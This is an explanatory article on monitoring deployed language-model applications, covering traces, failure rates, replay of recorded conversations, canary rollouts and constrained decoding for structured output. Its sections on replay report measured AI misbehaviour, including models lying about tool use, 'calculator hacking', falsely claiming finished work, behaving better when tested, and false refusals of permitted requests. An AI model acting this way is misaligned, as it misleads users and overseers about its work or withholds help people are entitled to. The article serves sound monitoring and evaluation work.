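# Monitoring deployed language-model applications: factual errors, toxic output, formatting failures and false refusals

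## What is monitored, and why tests before launch are not enough

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies build products on these models, such as support assistants, search tools and coding aids, and every one of these products gives some users bad responses. Monitoring means examining real users' requests and the responses they get, estimating how many responses are bad, and noticing when that number changes. The operator, the company that runs the product, is responsible for monitoring. Many operators rent the model from another company, the provider, and access it over the internet.

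The model is only one part of what a user deals with. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) describes applications built from several interacting components, such as repeated model calls, search components and external tools. Suppose an online retailer's support assistant gives 200,000 responses a day. That scale is fairly ordinary. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 26% of the deployed systems surveyed served between tens of thousands and more than a million users daily.

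A fault in any part of a deployed application can spoil its answer. When a customer asks a retailer's assistant whether she can return headphones she has already opened, the software places her question after a system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator writes and customers normally don't see. A search component then finds the help pages closest to her question and adds passages from them (retrieval-augmented generation). The model may request a tool call, such as looking up her order date, and the software adds the result. The model writes its response, a filter checks it for forbidden content, and the text appears on her screen.

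The answer can fail in four ways. A factual error is a false statement, such as a return window of 60 days when the shop allows 30. Toxic output is content that insults, threatens or demeans, or that the operator's rules forbid outright, such as swearing back at an angry customer. A formatting failure is a response in the wrong form for whatever has to use it, such as a refund request that the payment system cannot read because a bracket is missing. A false refusal turns away a request that the operator's policy allows, such as when a customer asks how to kill a frozen process on her laptop and the assistant lectures her about violence. Formatting failures and false refusals are easy to overlook because nobody is visibly harmed. A stricter filter against toxic output will often produce more false refusals.

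### When a successful request carries a wrong answer

Web servers attach a status code to each reply. Code 200 means the server handled the request, and codes in the 500s mean something broke. Operators have long monitored these codes along with latency, the time a reply takes. The false 60-day answer arrives with code 200 and as quickly as the true one would have. Of the four failures, only a formatting failure is likely to trigger an ordinary alarm, and only if it stops a later program that uses the output.

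In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026), who work for a company that routes traffic to models, call such failures silent, as opposed to loud failures, which set off alarms. They found one during a stress test, when two processes were serving the same conversation at once. Each read the history, added a turn and wrote the history back, and the second write erased the first. The model kept answering from the incomplete history, and every request returned the success code 200. Their catalogue has five entries, so it shows that such faults occur but not how common they are.

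Tools can also mislead a model without raising an error. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) presents a defence against API replies that are well formed and carry a success status code (200) but contain the wrong number, and it documents such replies in 15 real APIs. Even after a warning about the result, the models gave wrong answers 70.1% of the time. A short instruction permitting the answer "cannot be determined" cut that to 18.2%, and software that withheld the suspect value cut it to 1.7%. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) reports a failure in a personal assistant run with 4,286 automated tests. A bug stored an error page where news should have been, and the model wrote a fluent report on an industry crisis that had never happened.

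### Traces, rates, judges and gold sets

To catch failures like these, a person or an automated system has to examine the content of production traffic, which is the requests that real users send to the live service and the responses they get. This content is stored in traces. A trace is the stored record of one request, with its input, retrieved documents, tool calls, output, component versions and timings. If the assistant misstates the return window, the final answer alone doesn't show why, but an engineer can check the trace to see whether the search component fetched last year's policy or the model misread the current one.

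A failure rate is the share of a stated unit, such as responses or conversations, that meets a written definition of failure. Suppose the 200,000 daily responses fall into 50,000 conversations of four responses each, and 1,000 responses contain a factual error, no two of them in the same conversation. The failure rate is then 0.5% of responses and 2% of conversations. Both figures are correct, but an operator who compares the response rate from one month with the conversation rate from the next would wrongly conclude that the failure rate had quadrupled.

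Operators cannot read every response. At one minute per response, a single day's traffic would take 3,333 hours to read, or more than 400 people working eight-hour shifts. Operators therefore read a sample, and many also use a judge, which is a language model prompted to label another model's output as a failure or not. Both people and judges make mistakes, so their labels are checked against a gold set, a collection of examples with trusted expert labels. Pan and colleagues found that 74% of deployed systems still depended primarily on human reading in 2025.

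### What launch tests miss

Before launch, a team typically runs the new version on a set of prompts (the texts given to the model) and counts the failures. This is worth doing because prompts designed to provoke failures can expose a rare and serious fault before any customer encounters it. However, such a test cannot give a good estimate of how often the product will fail in use.

One problem is that tests before launch are too small to rule out rare failures. Suppose the retailer tests 1,000 prompts and finds no failures. The highest failure rate *p* compatible with that result at 95% confidence solves (1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, which gives about 0.3%. At 200,000 responses a day, that rate would mean about 600 failures daily. Even this bound assumes that the team drew its prompts at random from the requests customers will send, which it can't do before the product has customers.

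A chosen set of prompts can mislead about whether a new model will misbehave more or less than the last. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked this at OpenAI, using kinds of disallowed content whose rate in ChatGPT traffic had changed at least 1.5-fold between one model and the next. OpenAI's set of difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Those prompts came from real users, but they were unrepresentative because OpenAI had picked them for having caused trouble before. Replay, which gives recorded conversations to the new version, got the direction right 92% of the time, though it underestimated one misbehaviour 21-fold. The gap between the two methods is wide, but the comparison covers only a handful of content categories.

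Test prompts are also easy to distinguish from real use. When Williams and colleagues had a model sort transcripts, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of those from conventional tests as tests, against 5.38% of production conversations. It relied largely on cues such as exam-style questions. Developers of frontier models worry that a model may behave better when it is being tested. Retailers have the more ordinary problem that test prompts don't resemble messages from real customers, who paste in half an order confirmation, misspell the product and ask two things at once.

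Then there is chance. The model gives each possible next token (a word or part of one) a score *z*, and the software picks token *i* with probability

P(*i*) = exp(*z_i* / T) / Σ_j exp(*z_j* / T),

where T, the temperature, sets how adventurous the choice is. If only two tokens are in play and their scores differ by 1, the favourite wins 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the software always takes the favourite, so identical requests ought to give identical answers. They do not always. As Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain, providers process requests in batches, the other requests in a batch slightly alter the scores, and successive requests may run on different hardware. With exact repeats at temperature 0, *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) records distinct outputs in about 24%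 of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b, both older, small models.

Most of that variation is harmless rewording, but some of it is harmful, and a single test run will rarely reveal it. A prompt that produces a bad answer one time in fifty passes a single test 98% of the time and passes twenty in a row about two times in three. If 5,000 customers ask that question in a day, about 100 get the bad answer.

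Finally, a launch test describes the system only as it was that day. The retailer rewrites the system prompt and updates its help pages, and the provider may change the model. Developers choose when to adopt a new version of an ordinary software library, but a hosted model can change while its address stays the same, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers. All of them offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only two published a central list of which dated version a general name currently points to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they reach is the one in the published safety tests.

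Chauvin and colleagues looked for such changes from outside by sending hourly requests to 189 model endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, but none on OpenAI's 19. No provider confirmed a change, but the results suggest that an operator's exposure to such changes depends a good deal on which provider it uses.

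Users' questions also change. When returns pile up after Christmas or a courier goes on strike, the assistant faces questions nobody tested. In the OpenAI data, the typical misbehaviour rate moved more during the life of one model than between one model and the next, although Williams and colleagues warn that changes to the system prompt during that time complicate the comparison. Measuring production traffic detects all these shifts because it samples current conversations. It has drawbacks that launch tests lack: some customers have already had the bad answer, someone must handle their private conversations, and the traffic has no answer key. The two methods complement each other, and *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) recommends feeding production logs back into the next round of tests.

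### From server health to answer quality

Monitoring live software is a long-established practice. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, date the convergence on DevOps to about 2008. DevOps joins software development to operations, with automated testing throughout. Machine-learning operations, or MLOps, followed. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, write that it added checks on data quality, predictive performance and drift, which is change over time in the data or in the system's behaviour. These checks work well for a spam filter, which has two possible answers and is corrected by users when they move messages between folders. They suit a support assistant less well, because it can phrase a correct answer in many ways and most customers who get a wrong one never report it.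 Vendors now sell tools under the name LLMOps, but few organisations can reliably assess output quality in production beyond error rates and latency, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026).

The report by Rao and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The center held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao and colleagues sorted the participants' remarks, together with excerpts from 87 papers, and arrived at six categories of monitoring. The right-hand column below applies each category to the retailer.

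| Category | Question | For the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Are its statements about returns true? |
| Operational | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? | Do replies arrive within a few seconds? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Do customers understand and trust the answers? |
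| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | Can a stranger extract someone's address? |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and directives? | Does it respect consumer and privacy law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Do some groups of customers get worse help? |

The four failures fall mostly under functionality, with some overlap with human factors. The paper acknowledges that its categories overlap, and it describes best practices, validated methods and common terminology as "nascent". Its evidence is what practitioners said they lacked in spring 2025, so it identifies problems but doesn't measure how widespread they are. A later count also suggests that validation is limited. Of 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool, Naveed and colleagues found 45 with no formal evaluation, 24 with offline or controlled evaluations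 and only nine with an evaluation in live production. For generative AI, much of the evidence consists of vendors' claims.

On functionality, the workshop participants were more troubled by how to measure than by what to measure. They lacked ground truth, the trusted answers used to judge whether an output is right. In live use, these answers arrive late, are expensive to get or never come. A customer who was promised 60 days may discover the mistake on day 31. Participants also lacked baselines, without which nobody can tell whether a 0.5% failure rate is normal. One participant asked what happens to drift monitoring when operators act quickly on its results. This matters because a retailer that corrects its system prompt every Monday is comparing a slightly different system each week.

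Rao and colleagues list fragmented logs as the obstacle to operational monitoring. The components of an application run on different machines, and delays between them make it hard to capture the state of the whole application at one moment. At the retailer, the search team may hold one record of the headphones question, the orders team another and the model provider a third, with no shared identifier to show that all three belong to the same customer's request.

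## Building measurement into the service from the start

A shared identifier solves much of the problem of scattered logs. When the headphones question arrives, the retailer's software assigns it a random number and includes that number in every later call. The search component, the orders system and the filter each record the number with their own log entries. Each entry is a span, a timed record of one step, and the spans with the same number make up the trace. The operator has to set this up before launch because it can't add missing identifiers to the logs of past conversations.

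### What a trace must hold

A field is worth storing if someone will need it after a bad answer. The table below lists the fields a support assistant needs. The last column shows which have a standard name in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that lets different companies' monitoring tools exchange records.

| What the trace records | Question it answers | Standard field? |
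|---|---|---|
| Request and conversation identifiers | Which records belong to this customer's question? | Yes |
| Model requested and model served | Did the provider run the version the software asked for? | Yes, both |
| System prompt version | Which standing instructions did the model receive? | Full text only, if switched on |
| Search index version and passages retrieved | Did the model have the current returns policy? | Passages, if switched on; no index version |
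| Filter version and decision | Did the filter or the model turn the customer away? | No |
| Server address or pool | Does the fault affect only certain machines? | Address |
| Stop reason | Did the model finish, or hit its length limit? | Yes |
| Tool calls and results | Did the orders system send the wrong date, or did the model misread it? | Tool name; contents if switched on |
| User segment | Do some groups of customers get worse answers? | No |
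| Sampling probability | How many similar responses does this one represent? | No |

Recording versions matters most when several teams change the assistant on the same day. Suppose the search team rebuilds the index at ten, someone else edits the system prompt at two, and errors about returns double that day. If every trace records the index and prompt versions, an engineer can group the errors by each and see which change they follow. People forget to raise version numbers, so it is safer for the software to compute a hash of the prompt, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. The served-model field is weaker evidence because it holds only the name the provider reports, which can stay the same when the provider changes the model.

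The server field can help trace an overall decline to a fault in specific servers. If the assistant runs on ten equal pools of servers and a bad setting raises the failure rate from 0.5% to 5% in just one pool, the overall rate rises to 0.95%, which looks like a moderate worsening everywhere. Splitting the rate by pool shows that one pool's rate rose tenfold and the others' didn't change. A retailer that rents its model usually can't see the provider's pools, but it can record the address and region it called.

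Sampling probability is easy to leave out because it describes the monitoring rather than the service. Suppose reviewers read all 2,000 responses that customers marked as unhelpful in a day, plus a random 1% of the other 198,000. They find 200 failures among the marked responses and 10 among the 1,980 others. Dividing 210 failures by 3,980 responses gives 5.3%, which is far too high. Each randomly chosen response represents 100 unmarked responses, so the estimate is 200 + 10 × 100 = 1,200 failures in 200,000 responses, or 0.6%. Making this correction later requires knowing the probability with which the software picked each response.

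The timing of the sampling decision limits which fields it can use. OpenTelemetry lists a few fields that can guide the choice of which traces to keep and should therefore be set when a span opens, such as the requested model and the server address. The stop reason is not among them, because the model hasn't written anything yet. To keep every response that hit the length limit, an operator must hold all traces for a short time and decide after each response is complete.

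### A standard that is still changing

The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are useful but unfinished, and still have "Development" status. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported in June that version 1.42.0 of the project's conventions moved them to a separate repository, so that the group working on them no longer has to wait for the main release cycle. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) found that the new repository had no official release as of August 21, and recommended adopting the conventions while tracking their version.

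That advice matters because field names change between versions. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry says existing tools that emit version 1.36 or earlier should keep doing so unless the operator asks for the newer form. Two teams at the retailer can therefore both follow the instructions and record the same fact under different names. A chart that looks for only one name will miss part of the traffic, and if it counts failures, the missing data will look like an improvement. An empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting, as OpenTelemetry (2026) noted on its blog in November. Comparing the number of traces with the number of requests at the web server each day catches most such gaps.

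A standard field name also doesn't guarantee that the field will contain data. In the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Datadog engineer Groves (2026) addressed the gap between what the specification defines and what practitioners find in their own records. Someone has to map each AI framework's operations to the conventions, test the mapping and maintain it as the framework changes.

Recent additions to OpenTelemetry help with measuring quality. Wang describes a standard event that attaches an evaluator's score and explanation to a trace, so a judge's label can be stored with the response it rates. OpenTelemetry doesn't produce the score. The main specification has also adopted what Datadog calls context-scoped attributes. Software sets these once, and every record written within the same request inherits them. Once the programming libraries support them, the retailer could use these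 attributes to record the prompt version and user segment without changing each component's code.

### Privacy choices and what they cost

OpenTelemetry's guidance is that tools should not record the system prompt, the customer's messages or the model's answers by default, because this content is sensitive, often large, and may fall under regulation. A retailer that keeps the default gets timings and token counts but cannot discover from them that the assistant promised 60 days. The retailer can instead store the text in the trace, which the guidance considers suitable mainly for testing environments, or store it separately and keep only a reference in the trace. The guidance recommends separate storage for production, where it allows different access rules for conversations and technical data. OpenTelemetry has not yet settled on a common way to write the reference.

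Wang advises operators to write a policy before turning on content capture. It should cover where the software may capture text, what it filters out, where the records may go, how long they are kept and who can retrieve them. Each of these decisions limits the information available to whoever later investigates a failure.

If an operator can read conversations only from customers who consent, the error rate it measures can differ greatly from the rate for all customers. OpenAI's replay study used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow the company to use their data for model improvement. It also left out temporary chats, business accounts, employees and conversations with attached files, so Williams and colleagues describe their rates as most representative of that filtered traffic. If 60% of the retailer's customers consent and get errors 0.4% of the time, while the rest get them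 0.8% of the time, the true rate is 0.56% but the operator measures 0.4%. The operator can get some warning of such a difference by comparing the two groups on fields that contain no text, such as stop reasons and response lengths.

Removing identifiers protects customers if a record leaks, but it can also make answers impossible to check. If the software blanks out the order number and purchase date, a reviewer can't tell whether "you have until Friday" was true. Replacing each identifier with a consistent code keeps messages linked but doesn't make them anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and activity details could help an outsider identify users even when the identifier reveals nothing. They also cite legal obstacles to sharing logs without consent, which are a problem when the retailer suspects a fault in the rented model and wants to send the provider the conversations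 that show it.

The retailer can check a complaint against the original conversation only if it still has the text. If it deletes conversations after 30 days, the record of the false 60-day promise is gone by the time the shop refuses the customer's return on day 31. The retailer could keep the text for 90 days and the versions, labels and stop reasons for longer, since they reveal less about the customer. The right period depends on how late complaints usually arrive, which the retailer won't know when the service is new.

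Restricting who may read conversations slows debugging. An engineer who understands the search index may have to wait for permission to see the question it failed on, and such controls slowed Anthropic's investigation of degraded Claude answers in 2025. Some operators instead have software summarise conversations and show people only aggregated results. This leaves what Rao and colleagues, quoting the phrase, call a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". A summary can show that complaints about returns are rising, but an engineer needs the original wording to find out why.

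### Replaying old conversations with a new version

Complete traces also let the operator release changes more safely. The operator first replays recorded conversations with the new version, then releases it to a small group of customers and waits before extending it to more. Throughout, the operator keeps a tested way to restore the previous version.

For replay, the retailer picks recorded customer messages at random and keeps each conversation only up to that message. The new version writes an answer, and the same judge labels the old and new answers. The retailer must choose how much of the original request to hold fixed. Reusing the passages that the search component originally found isolates the effect of a new model or prompt. Running the search again also tests the index, but then a changed help page can alter the answer too. Replaying "please refund my headphones" with the real payment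 system attached would send a second refund, so tools need particular care.

The most detailed published test of whether replay predicts what happens after release comes from Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, who call their method deployment simulation. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four ChatGPT deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. A model judge with fixed prompts checked the final response in each conversation and counted 20 categories of misbehaviour, including harassment, sexual content and lying about tools. After release, the researchers applied the same judge prompts to real traffic so they could check each forecast against the responses users received.

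They registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, improved the replay software after the model was released, and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before they first looked at the results. The tests on the earlier releases were retrospective.

Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in disallowed content across three releases, a success rate of 92%. Even if those cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 64% to almost 100%. Including the other kinds of misbehaviour lowers the rate to 84%. When small changes are included, replay correctly predicted the direction of 20 of 27 changes in disallowed content, compared with 16 for the difficult prompts that OpenAI had relied on before.

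Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, with a median error of 1.5-fold. Selected GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 responses, show how uneven the forecasts were.

| Misbehaviour | Observed, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Observed, GPT-5.4 |
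|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and replay predicted this almost exactly, so the forecast would have been valuable to anyone deciding whether to release the model. The 21-fold underestimate was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. Replay predicted that the rate of calculator hacking would fall, but it tripled.

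Overall, replay did not beat the simple assumption that each rate would stay where it had been under the previous model. Williams and colleagues scored a forecast *p* against *K* cases found in *N* responses by the average negative log-likelihood,

L(*p*) = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

which is lower when the forecast made the observed count less surprising. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, and the statistical test gave no support for an advantage (p = 0.66). This score gives common misbehaviours more weight: an error by the same factor costs about ten times as much in a category that is ten times as frequent. Calculator hacking alone accounts for most of replay's deficit, though a small one remains without it.

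Many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favored the "no change" forecast. Replay had the smaller error, measured as a ratio, in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the nine whose rates changed less. However, an operator can't know beforehand which rates will change substantially, and a forecast of a large rise might be one of replay's errors.

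The researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 to find where the errors came from. Because the model and the conversations matched real traffic, any remaining gap had to come from the replay software. That gap explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect imitation of the production environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect a difference between the software that generated the replayed responses and the software that serves users, which they have since addressed. The retailer can run the same check with little effort by replaying its current version first. If replay can't reproduce a failure rate the retailer already knows, there is little reason to trust its forecast for the next version.

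Replay can also uncover kinds of failure that nobody was counting. An automated search through simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking before it reached users in GPT-5.1. This is only one success, and the misbehaviour was fairly common. OpenAI says the lowest rate the method can detect is about one case in 200,000 messages, which for the retailer would be one response a day.

None of the 20 categories covers ordinary factual mistakes, broken formats or false refusals. OpenAI expects the method to extend to any behaviour measurable in deployment. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown how accurate the forecasts would be for these three of the retailer's four failures.

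### Tools, agents and borrowed conversations

Replay is much harder for agents, which carry out tasks through long series of tool calls. One coding task can involve hundreds of calls that read and change files, and those files have usually changed by the time of the replay. Williams and colleagues tested a substitute on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using another language model to simulate the tools. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. A second model then judged which sessions were real. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

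The support assistant's tools are simpler, and its traces already hold many of the results needed. If the new version looks up the same order date, the replay software can return the stored result. If it makes a call the old version never made, there is no stored result. An invented date could make a sound answer look false, so it is better to mark those conversations as unresolved and count them. A high count is a sign that the new version behaves differently.

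Outsiders, and companies with no traffic of their own, have no private conversations to replay. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who work at OpenAI, tried a public substitute called WildChat, a set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users let researchers publish their transcripts in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five newer OpenAI models write a new final response to each. They then compared the rates of 19 categories of misbehaviour in these responses with the rates in OpenAI's private traffic.

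Forecasts for the three most recent models were off by a factor of about three on average. Across all five models, 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. The forecasts are too coarse to show whether a rate has doubled, but they can separate common misbehaviours from rare ones because rates across the categories span four orders of magnitude. WildChat conversations also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though the models in the original conversations did not show this behaviour.

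For six categories of misbehaviour connected with agent work, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work, forecast errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. The sampled conversations gave a model little opportunity to mishandle a long task, since about two-thirds had at most two user messages and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The 37-fold figure may understate the problem, because Sheahan and Carroll checked their forecasts against ChatGPT traffic, which contains far fewer agent sessions than OpenAI's coding product.

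Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the answers. The resulting ranking agreed closely with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, on the 11 models that both covered. Nobody can check the forecast rates for the other companies' models without those companies' private traffic. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, although a second OpenAI judge produced almost the same order.

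The retailer would learn little about returns and couriers from WildChat. Before the first launch, it would probably do better to replay old chats between customers and human staff, if its privacy terms allow that.

### Canary, waiting period, rollout and rollback

Replay can't show how customers react to a new answer, because it stops after one response. To observe those reactions, a team can use a canary release, which gives the new version to a small share of real customers. At the retailer, 1% of traffic is 500 conversations and 2,000 responses a day. If the new version fails 5% of the time, about 100 responses a day will be bad, compared with 10,000 in a full release.

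The retailer should assign customers to the canary at random and keep them there. Software can hash each customer number into one of 100 groups, give group 0 the new version and use group 1, which stays on the old version, as the comparison. Returning customers then get the same version, and no conversation switches versions halfway. Because both groups use the service over the same period, a courier strike affects them equally. If the retailer compared the canary with last week's results instead, it would wrongly attribute the strike's effects to the release. Volunteers and employees are poor choices for the canary because they ask different questions than customers in general.

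The team then waits, because some failures take time to appear. Weekend customers differ from weekday ones, and a wrong promise about a refund may not produce a complaint for days. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 traffic for two weeks, starting a week after release. For the retailer, a week is a sensible minimum. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the canary's 14,000 responses in that time would contain about 70 failures. Whether that is enough depends on the smallest change the retailer needs to detect. The team should write down what would stop the release before starting the canary, because after a week of work everyone involved will want to read a doubtful result as a good one.

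The rollout then widens in steps, perhaps to 5%, 25% and finally all customers, with a pause at each, because some problems may not show up at low traffic. A filter that keeps up with 2,000 responses a day may time out at 200,000. If the software then lets unchecked answers through, toxic output will rise even though the model hasn't changed. A failure that occurs once in 50,000 responses will probably not appear in a week of canary traffic, but should appear about four times a day at full scale.

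Rollback means returning to the previous version, and it works only if that version can still run. The retailer has to keep the old model name, system prompt, filter settings and tool definitions together, because an old prompt with a new filter is an untested combination. It must also check that the provider still offers the old model and that the old software can read conversations saved by the new software. The retailer should roll back the search index software too, but keep the help pages in the index current. If it changed its returns policy on Monday, restoring last Friday's index would bring back the old policy and create the error the rollback was meant to remove.

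Rehearsing a rollback shows how long it takes. At 200,000 responses a day, the assistant sends an average of about 5,600 every 40 minutes. If 5% of them fail, a 40-minute rollback allows about 280 more bad answers. The retailer can rehearse on a few customers by switching the canary group back to the old version and forward again before the wider rollout begins. Rollback doesn't help people who have already received a wrong answer. To reach them, the retailer can search its traces for every conversation the faulty version handled, provided it recorded the version and still has a lawful way to connect the conversation to a customer.

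## Formatting failures: what code can check on every response

Formatting failures are the cheapest of the four to detect, because ordinary code can check all 200,000 responses a day without a judge or a human reader. Suppose the retailer's assistant returns every response as JSON, a text format that programs can read, with the customer's message in one field and any action in another. A refund might be written as `{"order": "48213", "amount": 79.90, "currency": "EUR"}`. The table lists the failures from easiest to hardest to detect.

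| Failure | Example | What code can check |
|---|---|---|
| Output does not parse | A bracket is missing | Whether a JSON parser accepts the text |
| Output breaks the schema | The amount is "about eighty euros" | Whether fields, types and values follow the written rules |
| Output is cut off | The message ends in mid-sentence | The stop reason in the trace |
| Tool call has bad arguments | The model calls a refund tool without an order number | The list of tools and the rules for each |
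| Output breaks a length or language instruction | A German customer gets an English reply | Word counts and a language-identification program |
| Form is valid but content is wrong | The refund is 799 euros for a 79.90-euro order | Only values that code can look up elsewhere |

### From brackets to tool calls

A parser reads the text as JSON and stops at the first error. If the text parses, a validator compares it with a JSON Schema, which describes the permitted fields and values. The refund schema might require all three fields, make the amount a number of at least zero, limit the currency to euros and pounds, and forbid any other fields. The validator reports which rules the output breaks. The retailer should store that report in the trace, because an engineer can diagnose the failure more easily from "amount is not a number" than from "invalid".

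A cut-off response often looks like a parsing failure. Together AI's *Troubleshooting structured output generation* (2025) lists unterminated strings and repeated newlines among the symptoms. JSON allows blank space between its elements, so a model can write newlines until it reaches its length limit without breaking JSON's syntax rules. Code can use the stop reason to distinguish cut-off responses from ordinary syntax errors. They need a different remedy because another attempt with the same limit will probably be cut off too. Plain prose has no closing bracket to check for, so the stop reason may be the only sign that a response ended early, for example before it gave a customer the exception to a returns policy.

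Tool calls need a schema for each tool and a check that the tool exists. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) counts a call as invalid if it lacks a required parameter, has a value of the wrong type, requests an unknown action or names a tool the model was not offered. Code can apply these tests before the tool runs, which matters when, for example, the tool sends money.

The share of invalid tool calls can mislead if nobody counts the calls that should have happened. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's use of vLLM, open-source software for running models, to test Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 on about 4,000 requests. Moonshot, a Chinese company, had produced 1,286 tool calls with no schema errors on its own service. The vLLM version produced only 248, of which 30 were invalid. It had dropped a setting that marks where the assistant's turn begins, so the model often continued the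 conversation as plain text when it should have called a tool.

After repairs to this and other faults, the model made 1,325 calls, of which 318 were invalid, often because it called a tool that appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available. The invalid share doubled from 12% to 24%, but valid calls rose from 218 to 1,007. A chart of schema errors alone would have made the repairs look like a regression, so the retailer should also track tool calls per 1,000 conversations. Moonshot's later test suite for companies that host its models, described in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, measures both whether the model calls tools at the right times and whether the calls fit their schemas.

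Length is easy to count, but the team has to decide whether a limit of 100 words means 100 or "about 100". Language identification is reliable on a full paragraph but poor on very short messages such as "OK, thanks", which are best left out of that check. A separate count of characters from unexpected alphabets can reveal faults such as the stray foreign characters in some of Claude's output in 2025. A schema check would miss such characters inside a text field. In 2026, a developer on the OpenAI community forum reported foreign scripts appearing there, just before the closing quotation mark.

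Code can also check citations, for example whether an answer about returns names one of the help pages the search component found. These checks should run again after every prompt change. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey tested two small models on 30 cases per task. Stricter instructions about output format improved data extraction for both models. But appending generic rules to the user prompt reduced one model's passes on a test of citations and content from 26 of 30 to 9. The sample is small, but the drop is too large to attribute to chance.

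### Constrained decoding

A validator finds a bad response after the model has written it. Constrained decoding prevents many such responses by limiting the model to tokens that keep the output valid. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual method, in which software prepares each schema once. The software converts the schema into a pattern, and the pattern into a finite-state machine, which records the positions the output can reach and what may follow each one. It then lists the tokens allowed at every position. Schemas with unlimited nesting need a more capable parser that tracks which brackets are open.

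Before the model chooses each token, the software finds the current position, looks up the set *M* of legal tokens, and sets the score of every other token to minus infinity. The model then chooses at random as usual, but illegal tokens have probability zero and the legal ones share the full 100% in the same proportions as before. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) gives a simple example in which only a quotation mark (to start a field name) or a closing brace may follow an opening brace. If the model had given these 60% and 10%, with the other 30% going to words like "Sure", their new probabilities would be 86% and 14%. The refund schema would also rule out the closing brace, because three required fields are still missing.

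Speed is no longer much of an objection to constrained decoding. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) report that, for JSON that follows a schema, their method computes the set of legal next tokens up to 30 times faster than earlier methods, with overall throughput close to that of unconstrained generation.

The guarantee, according to *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), is that any completed string obeys the grammar if the engine, the software that enforces it, is exact. A response that hits the length limit is incomplete, so the guarantee does not cover it. Many engines are also not exact, as *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) found by testing six of them on about 10,000 schemas, most of them from real software. In the table, each engine's column gives the share of schemas it accepted, then the share of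 those for which the output was valid.

| Schemas | Model alone, valid | Guidance | XGrammar | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 98%, 98% | 100%, 93% | 89%, 100% |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65% | 90%, 96% | 91%, 87% | 30%, 97% |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13% | 60%, 69% | 69%, 41% | 9%, 100% |

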